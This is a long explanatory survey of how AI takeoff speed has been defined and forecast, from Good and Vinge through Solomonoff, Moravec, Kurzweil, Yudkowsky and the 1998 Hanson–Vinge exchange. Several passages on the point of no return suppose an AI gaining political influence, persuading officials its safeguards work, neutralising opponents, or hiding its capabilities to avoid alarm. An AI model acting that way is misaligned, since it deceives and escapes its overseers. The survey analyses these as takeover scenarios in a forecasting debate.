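# Forecasting AI takeoff speed before advanced systems exist: the methods, the early debates and how they have been judged

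## What takeoff speed means and why early data leave it open

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the change from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed is how long that change would take. A hard takeoff would last hours to weeks and give little warning; a soft takeoff would last years or longer, so people could see it happening and respond. The subject goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later used the word singularity for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future much harder to predict. Good, Vinge and most of the people who argued with them had no machine near human level to measure, so much of the literature is about how to forecast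 takeoff speed without data on it.

Takeoff speed determines which preparations can work. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to negotiate treaties and researchers time to test safety methods and drop the ones that fail, whereas in one lasting hours, people would have to rely on what they had already put in place. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) found many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and hardly any in a hard one, whose onset he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake.

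### A start, an end and a clock

A takeoff estimate such as "three years" is meaningful only if its start and end points are defined. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in calendar time, starting when a machine roughly matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. Takeoff ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises Bostrom's classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts itself describes takeoff more loosely, as AI going from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one, and concedes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

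Writers also disagree about whether to measure takeoff in calendar time or in economic time, which passes faster when the economy grows faster. If world output doubled four times during a takeoff that lasted two calendar years, the economy would grow as much as it now does in about a century.

Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with three other things. One is timelines, the forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can believe that human-level AI is a century away and that the takeoff will then be over in a week. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that Vinge's claim combined both ideas. Vinge expected superhuman AI to appear within a few decades, and to remake itself and the world within a few years of that. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that such changes could happen over a billion years, so the timing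 was the radical part of the claim.

Continuity is also a separate question. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what its past trend would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years the past trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If a score that has risen one point a year jumps twenty points at once, the discontinuity is twenty years. A score that has tripled every year and keeps tripling shows no discontinuity, even if the consequences are drastic.

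The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but can be measured only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the underlying rate is the same. How sudden a change looks also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, points out that the last 10,000 years of world output fit a single accelerating trend, yet on a scale of millennia the industrial revolution seems to come from nowhere. The post calls such curves "continuous, but fast", which is probably the least confusing label available.

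The gains from a takeoff may stay within one project (a local takeoff) or spread through the whole economy (a global one). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hanson used the word "foom" for a hard takeoff inside a single AI or project. Hanson rejected foom, but he thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months, with no one project far ahead of the rest. His view is often called "slow", which obscures how fast he thought the economy could grow. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) described the debate as one between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous, distributed acceleration, so a single pair of labels covered speed, continuity and location.

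### How the labels drifted

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson's own comment, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), quoted Vinge as saying that a soft takeoff would take "about a century". Vinge replied that September in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded. It sorted possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, but gave no durations. In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave durations again, but a soft takeoff now took "years" rather than a century, and its exact beginning and end might be debatable. A hard takeoff took perhaps less than 100 hours and came without obvious precursors. The talk had no term for a takeoff of intermediate length, such as six months.

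Later writers measured takeoff between different points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for human labour, so the 20% starting point represents about $10 trillion of work a year.

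Davidson admits that his starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. Starting at 5% might capture only one or two isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. He starts below human level because he thinks the larger dispute is about the stretch from AI that is subhuman but hugely important to AI at human level, which Bostrom's measure leaves out. Davidson's model gives a median of about three years for that stretch, and he guesses that the next one, from human level to superintelligence, would take under a year.

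Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed without a start or end point. In his definition, as quoted by AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. The definition depends on world output, not on AI or intelligence, and even a slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth, since output now takes about 25 years to double. AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times that number. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so on its figures the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff.

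### One transition under each definition

In one hypothetical scenario, AI can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional in year 0, and there is enough hardware for it to replace everyone who does such work. Three years earlier, AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive work. Five years after year 0, AI far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Many companies share in the gains throughout.

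| Definition | Reading of the clock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's usage as Hanson quoted it in 1998 | 5 years, against "about a century" | Too quick for soft |
| Vinge in 2005 | 5 years | Soft |
| Bostrom | 5 years | Moderate |
| Davidson | 3 years, ending in year 0 | Close to the median forecast |
| Christiano | None; depends on world output | Slow or fast |
| AI Impacts on discontinuity | None; depends on the earlier trend | Continuous if on trend |

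Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to 100% automation, a period that ends just as the five years begin. Had the five years covered that period instead, takeoff would have been slower than the median of his simulations, 2.9 years, but faster than the 80th percentile, 7.6 years.

A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, argues that AI could improve at a steady pace for years and still have no large effect on the economy until just before it transforms everything. Takeoff would then be slow if measured by the technology but fast if measured by GDP. Whether it would be slow by Christiano's test depends on how quickly AI adds to output, which the scenario leaves open. One reply to the post gave an example in which human workers produce 1 unit a year, AI is a perfect substitute for them, and AI's output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output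 goes from 1 unit to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI was producing 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make it a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

If AI's output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only an eighth of a unit, and takes the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before, AI had added about 12% to the total. Even with normal growth in human output, the total would have risen by only about a quarter, well short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast. In this simple model, takeoff changes from slow to fast at a yearly growth factor of about three. AI improves smoothly in both cases, and both are compatible with the same five years between human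 level and superintelligence.

### World output as a yardstick

A big advantage of Christiano's definition is that statisticians already measure world output. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI could readily automate is much harder to observe. But he doesn't use growth rates as his main measure, because bottlenecks could hold back GDP for years while AI capabilities advance rapidly.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, has taken the objection further. He thinks the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster economic growth and loss of control would both result from advancing AI, but they may depend on different capabilities and could take very different amounts of time to follow. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors.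 An AI that tried to gain political influence, or merely to persuade officials that its safeguards worked, might need far less time.

Kokotajlo gives two scenarios in which Christiano's test would mislead. In the first, useful AI takes years to be deployed, while everyone can see research accelerating and grows alarmed. When the economy finally responds, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This counts as a fast takeoff, though people had years of warning. In the second, a government pools the country's computing centres and suddenly has a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy, so output still completes its four-year doubling and the takeoff counts as slow, but by then the AI has already neutralised its opponents. Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff speed by conditions before the point of no return: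 whether smaller failures have given warning, whether the AI systems in use differ from one another, how widely people recognise the danger, how many projects are near the front, and how strange and hurried the world has become. A drawback of this proposal is that no statistical office publishes measures of these conditions.

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to follow its ancient trend. Growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A critic replied that the world average hides earlier acceleration in Britain. Population growth there rose from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, which was already extraordinary by earlier standards. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading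 countries would be a better measure than the world total, and gave the historical case less weight afterwards. His argument still holds without a strong historical example, because when two effects have different causes and different delays, the timing of one is a poor guide to the timing of the other.

GDP could also miss a takeoff for other reasons. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports two that Yudkowsky raised: regulators may keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market, and an AI that wants to avoid alarm may hide what it can do. Price indices can also obscure large differences in AI capability. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100. If AI makes half of it ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, so a thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes the index by only about a tenth.

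### Two curves with the same beginning

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure AI capability and when to start timing takeoff, forecasters could still infer little about its speed from early measurements, for a mathematical reason.

If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a constant proportional rate k, its value after time t is e^(kt), an exponential, which solves dy/dt = ky. If the growth rate instead starts at k and rises in proportion to the quantity, so that a system twice as capable improves at twice the proportional rate, the value is 1/(1 − kt), a hyperbola, which solves dy/dt = ky². The exponential always takes the same time to double, while each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, and the hyperbola becomes infinite at kt = 1.

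| kt | Exponential e^(kt) | Hyperbola 1/(1 − kt) | Hyperbola higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 10 | about 300% |

Andreas Ehn, commenting on the 2008 blog post *Better word than "singularity"*, described a process that would trace the second curve. Computers double in speed every two years while humans design them. Then machines as clever as humans take over the design work. Their first doubling takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has become infinite. Ehn noted that physical limits would end the process sooner. A shakier assumption is that each doubling takes as much work as the last. If each took twice as much, the machines' added speed would only offset the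 added work, so every doubling would take two years and the curve would be an ordinary exponential.

If k is 10% a year, the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 10, but after two years it differs from the exponential by only 2%. Measurement errors of a few per cent would hide that difference. The forecaster also has to estimate k from the data, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If growth is hyperbolic and the forecaster sees 1.25 in year 2, an exponential with a growth rate of 11.2% instead of 10% fits that value and misses the true value in year 1 by only 0.6%. The same exponential predicts 2.7 for year 9, when the true value is 10.

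More data would help, but slowly. With errors of 3% per reading, it would take roughly a thousand independent readings over the first two years to detect the bend with ordinary statistical confidence. By year 5 about a dozen would be enough, but half the time would be gone. The same early data could also fit a curve that levels off. An S-shaped (logistic) curve with the same initial growth rate and a ceiling at 10 reaches 1.22 at kt = 0.2, as the exponential does. The early record is therefore compatible with an explosion, steady growth or an eventual halt. These calculations also assume that one growth law holds throughout. If the feedback starts only when AI does a large part of AI research, earlier readings cannot show it, however precise they are.

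The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind rests on an assumption that early data cannot check. Economic history shows how sharply growth has accelerated before, which is a useful guide if AI is another acceleration of the same kind. Precedents such as human evolution, nuclear weapons and chess programs show how sudden other advances were, but people on either side of the debate can usually find one that suits them, a habit the Astral Codex Ten essay calls "reference class tennis". Mathematical models of research calculate how long takeoff would last from assumptions about effort and diminishing returns, and small changes in those assumptions can change the result from steady growth to an explosion. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect the opinions of experts, who cannot observe the later stages of AI progress either. Measurements of partial automation, in which AI does some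 of the work of AI research, come closest to observing the feedback, but a speed-up measured while people still do part of the work may not hold once they do none.

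## Early positions from Good to Kurzweil

I. J. Good relied on almost none of this evidence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he deduced an intelligence explosion from a definition in a few lines. Most of the paper is about how a brain might store and recall meanings, which he thought the machine's designers would need to understand. Writers over the next forty years mostly accepted that better machines would lead to still better ones, but they disagreed about how long that would take, which Good's argument does not cover.

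### Good's argument, premise by premise

The argument has four steps:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

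Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. The factor of two was a guess, but it was the closest he came to a claim about takeoff speed. If he was right, anyone who could afford a human-level machine could reach ultraintelligence by paying twice as much, without a long period of development in between.

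Good's definition doesn't guarantee that his machine could design machines "better than itself". He compared it with any one person, but teams design computers. A machine that outthinks every engineer individually may still be a worse designer than ten thousand of them working together. The explosion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too fast. If the second machine adds half of the first machine's ability, the third adds a quarter of it, the fourth an eighth and so on, the machines will improve forever without reaching twice the ability of the first.

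Even if the improvements stay large, the argument puts no limit on how long each one takes. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as its predecessor, so that ten generations multiply ability about a thousandfold. If each generation takes a week to design and build, the thousandfold gain takes ten weeks. If each takes ten years, the gain takes a century. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, the gain takes 1,023 years. All three cases fit Good's premises, but only the first resembles an explosion.

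Good's one remark about pace suggests gradual improvement rather than a sudden event. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He thought simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. A machine that improves by acquiring hardware can improve only as fast as someone can pay for and build it.

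### Artificial researchers who make computing cheaper

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), Ray Solomonoff, who had spent decades working on how to mechanise inductive inference, added a timescale and compared machines with a whole profession, where Good had compared them with one clever person. One of his milestones was a machine with near-human problem-solving ability in fields such as computer science. The next was a machine with about the capacity of the entire computer science community, and the last was one with many times that capacity. He estimated that it would take roughly ten years to get from the first of these to the second, because by then people could afford ten thousand copies of the human-level machine, and he wrote equations for the final stage.

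Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on the machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

By the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. By the second, computing power per dollar improves at a proportional rate that rises with the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years, which was his estimate of the existing trend. Combining the equations gives

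dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The squared term makes c grow like a hyperbola and reach infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point" and put it 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

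The growth is also very uneven. With R = 0.1, the community takes a little over five years to double, another four and a half to reach ten times its original size, and one more year to reach a hundred times. In the model, its size becomes infinite about six weeks later. During the first half of this takeoff, the research community grows by about 14% a year, which is fast but hardly alarming.

In a worked example, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point around 2036. He was less sure when the software would exist. The bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely.

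He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he claimed only that growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely. The doubtful assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past falls had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered. The second equation relies on that faith, because it assumes that twice as many researchers always make progress twice as fast, however much of the easy work their predecessors have already done.

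Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar but simpler argument for growth to infinity in a November 1996 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He used the same series of ever-shorter doublings as Andreas Ehn's later example, in which computing power becomes infinite four years after machine researchers reach human level. Robin Hanson had already objected that nobody knew how the difficulty of getting smarter grows with intelligence. It might grow so fast, he said, that smarter beings take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive form of Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) would outrun any task, however its difficulty scaled. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and asked for the argument behind the doublings.

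Hanson had found the premise that Good left out. Yudkowsky's example, like Ehn's, depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. Past doublings support that only for the levels of difficulty that human researchers have already met. A day later, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a passage from it that uses the same doublings to arrive at a date of 2021. In September 1998, Yudkowsky called the doublings an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument for it.

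### Vinge and the speed of thought

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It might come through computers that become intelligent, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge used no equations. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and used an analogy with evolution to estimate how fast progress would be afterwards.

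Natural selection tests a change in the world, over generations. People can imagine the result first, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines running such mental simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as large as the one between humans and other animals. He expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution because superhuman minds could also create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale.

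The analogy supports a large change of pace but doesn't establish how large. If another thousandfold speed-up applied to everything in a research programme, ten years of work would take less than four days. If a tenth of the work were physical experiments that couldn't be sped up, the whole programme would still take about a year. Vinge didn't say how long the change would take. He wrote that it might come "in the blink of an eye", and also that developments people had placed a million years off would probably happen in the next century. When he asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity began, he answered, "I have only analogies to point to." His example of major changes within hours was a story by the science fiction writer Greg Bear.

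Vinge also expected the programming to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He used this point to estimate the date, but it also bears on takeoff speed, because the first such machine would have computing power to spare.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the hardware trend

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tied the arrival of intelligent machines to the price of computing. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of the 1999 book *Robot*, he compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with computer vision programs that do similar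 work, and concluded that matching the retina would take a billion operations a second. Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger, he put the figure for the whole brain at 100 trillion operations a second.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounted how these numbers had changed. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and estimated that matching the brain would take one trillion operations a second. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could build that much computing in ten years. For *Mind Children* (1988) he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons, got ten trillion, and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he scaled up by volume instead, got 100 trillion, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that by about 2030. He now expected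 ten times the computing for a tenth of the money, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

All of these are dates of arrival, and they imply a takeoff speed only on the assumption that the hardware trend continues unchanged after machines reach human level. Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, a budget that buys one brain's worth of computing power buys ten brains' worth five years later and a thousand after fifteen. If intelligence grows at the same rate as computing power, this is a soft takeoff. The trend also makes the arrival date fairly robust, since a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts it by only five years.

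At a workshop in August 1992, Vinge reported, most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge thought that in that case there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it.

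The assumption that intelligence keeps pace with computing was the weaker part of Moravec's case. In a March 1998 exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Hanson asked whose computers were supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was the median researcher's, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. Moravec's assumption rested on a correlation, with no mechanism to explain it. In the same discussion, Moravec proposed to build robots up through several stages, following the evolution of the brain, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs a lot of accumulated knowledge. Such staged development makes a sudden jump to human level less likely, but this doesn't apply to progress beyond that level. In a 1970s essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec had suggested that something much faster might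 completely replace evolution based on DNA.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend from computing to technology as a whole, and argued that the rate of progress is rising. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he recalled a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it required a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but expected it sooner because the rate would rise. His essay *Reinventing humanity* estimates that the whole twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It projects another 20 years' worth by 2014, the same again in the following seven years, and on the order of 20,000 years' worth over the whole twenty-first century.

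If the intervals kept halving, from 14 years to 7 to 3½, progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's total for the century is finite, so he had in mind a fast exponential, with the rate of progress doubling about once a decade. On that curve, a hundred years of progress at the rate of 2000 takes about 30 calendar years. The unit is hard to check because nobody can observe "a year of progress" directly, and someone has to decide how many such years the transistor or the jet engine was worth.

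Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029, when AI would be able to do everything a human can, and 2045, when people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with it, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports. A takeoff over those sixteen years would be soft but steep. In *So what is the singularity?*, Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. Even if machines already equalled all of that human intelligence in 2029, their power would have to double about every six and a half months to reach that level by 2045.

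Kurzweil included Good's feedback in his forecast, describing machines with access to their own design that would improve themselves in an "increasingly rapid redesign cycle". But he put the merger of people and machines before that cycle, and he expected the cycle to follow the curve that technology was already on. His expectation about the curve is an extra premise, and his evidence for it consists of trends that human engineers produced. Vinge suggested in 2005 that this premise might fail because the effectiveness of software might rise only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount, so exponential growth in computing would bring only linear gains in what computers can do.

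### Yudkowsky's self-rewriting AI

By 1998 Yudkowsky was putting less weight on hardware. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) discussed a seed AI, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Its intelligence depends on its power (the computing available to it) and its efficiency (how much intelligence it gets out of that power), and added intelligence helps it find further gains in efficiency. If each added unit of intelligence leads to efficiencies worth only half a unit more, an initial gain of one unit grows to two in total and the AI stalls. If each unit leads to at least one more, the gains sustain themselves. Yudkowsky called this threshold the Transcend Point, and thought an AI would probably reach it once it understood its own architecture.

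Like Good's argument, this condition concerns the size of the gains, not the time between them. Yudkowsky based his view of the speed on two further claims. The first was that an AI would program faster and better than people because it could perceive code directly, as the visual cortex lets people perceive shapes. Adding computing power might take months, but the AI could use its existing hardware more efficiently. The second was that the first seed AI might use computing power very inefficiently. If its crude code needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain, matching the brain's efficiency would free 99% of its hardware for further thinking. On this argument, Vinge's remark about late software becomes a reason to expect a hard takeoff.

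Yudkowsky forecast a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and pass it rapidly. But by the same reasoning, if human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the process that wires the brain, the seed AI might reach human-level ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power, with no more in reserve. It could then stay at that level for years, though he guessed no more than ten. He repeatedly conceded that the philosopher Max More, who doubted any immediate jump from human-level to superhuman AI, could be right.

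There was little evidence to draw on. Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI, but it could not program new domains for itself. Solomonoff had noted in 1985 that Lenat also could not get it to devise good heuristics for itself. That its self-improvement stalled fits Yudkowsky's idea of an early bottleneck but provides no data on what happens after one.

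Yudkowsky's dates from this period were goals. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for a seed AI, because he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnological weapons could destroy humanity. He wrote that the target was not the most likely date. He later declared everything he had produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", so these essays are a poor guide to what he argued against Hanson in 2008.

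### Vinge's two camps in 2005

In his 2005 talk, Vinge sorted existing visions of the singularity by how long the transition would last. He listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, Moravec's *Robot* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* under soft takeoff. The only work he listed under hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", which he had cited in 1993. He still considered a hard takeoff plausible and even likely. He thought it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup that its makers had not fully intended, or at the climax of an arms race.

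Vinge compared the precursors of a hard takeoff with those of an avalanche or an earthquake, and added that such an event was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Experts know which slopes and faults are dangerous but can seldom say when one will give way. Similarly, the symptoms he had listed in 1993 would show that the singularity was getting closer, but not when it would begin. He estimated that the time a new idea took to spread had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, and he expected ideas to spread faster still and automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs. He thought the event that set off the singularity would still probably surprise everyone, perhaps including the researchers responsible.

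Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff and thought people could improve the odds by working on intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to extend human thinking. This work might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events and keep some control. Yudkowsky had agreed in 1998 that enhancing people would be the slower route, since enhanced minds must invent better technology before they can be improved again, so he expected AI to get there first. Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted the point and proposed that the research be public and its benefits widely shared.

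| Author | Year | Expected speed | Mechanism | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Not stated | Machines design better machines | Deduction from a definition |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | About 10 years from one human-level machine to the equal of a research community, then about 11 to far beyond it | Artificial researchers make computing cheaper | Price trend and equations |
| Moravec | 1988, 1999 | Not stated; years to decades if the trend holds | Cheaper computing | Price trend and estimates of the brain's capacity |
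| Vinge | 1993 | Faster than any earlier technical revolution | Faster simulation of ideas | Analogy with evolution |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | 4 years from human level to infinite computing power | AI researchers speed up hardware progress | Extrapolated doublings |
| Yudkowsky | 1998 | A sudden rise past human level, or a stall of up to 10 years | AI rewrites its own code | Reasoning about program design |
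| Kurzweil | 2001, 2005 | About 16 years, from 2029 to 2045 | Merger with machines and faster redesign | Trends across many technologies |
| Vinge | 2005 | Years (soft) or perhaps under 100 hours (hard) | AI, networks or amplified human intelligence | Analogy with natural disasters |

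## The 1998 exchange over Vinge's singularity

Seven years before that talk, Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge to defend the idea that the transition would be fast. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's singularity, and 13 did, counting Hanson himself. They included Max More, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Good, Moravec and the economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian were also invited but did not comment, which left Hanson to make most of the economic case. Vinge replied to every commenter, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join an open discussion on the Extropians mailing list. Eight of the comments, including Hanson's but not Yudkowsky's, reappeared as a book chapter in 2013.

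Hanson limited the discussion to Vinge's idea because people discussing the singularity usually covered too many topics to examine any single point. This exchange also covered many topics, but several participants argued about takeoff speed, and some of their arguments are still used.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom thought that writers used "the singularity" to mean at least three different things, which he called Verticality (technology starts to advance extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates superhuman AI) and Unpredictability (nobody can know beforehand what the world will be like afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. It was unclear, for example, whether there would have been a singularity if progress became extremely fast and superhuman AI arrived, but people had predicted the results fairly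 well.

Only Verticality concerns takeoff speed, and the other two claims don't imply it. Bostrom illustrated this with nanotechnology, meaning machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules. He expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by the standards of 1998 but no singularity, because people would still have to design every complicated machine, and it would take several years for most goods to come from the new process. He thought superintelligence without nanotechnology might change important features of the world in a very short time, but nothing would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

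Bostrom had suggested in 1997 that Unpredictability should have its own name, "the horizon", because people used it as an excuse to stop thinking. Others later built on his division. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in the literature and credited Bostrom with noticing the three main groups. He added that a "fast" singularity could be fast on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human life or history. An essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) pointed out that strong versions of the claims contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 assumes that people can predict what happens after that point, which contradicts the strong version of Unpredictability.

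In his replies, Vinge reduced his concept to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Neither statement specifies how long a takeoff would last. He described Verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and supported it mostly with the evolution analogy he had used in 1993. He said the commenters criticized Unpredictability most often, and he spent more of his replies on it than on speed.

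### Does superintelligence follow at once?

More's comment was entirely about speed. Unlike most people who heard Vinge's idea, he had no doubt that human-level AI could be built. But he rejected the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More disputed the assumption that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and that cognitive scientists had not created anything smarter. An AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up the work and get just as much done. Speed alone would produce what Vinge called weak superhumanity, and Vinge had remarked that a very fast dog still can't play chess. More thought that going further would take fundamentally better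 ideas about intelligence, so large improvements might need years, decades or even centuries.

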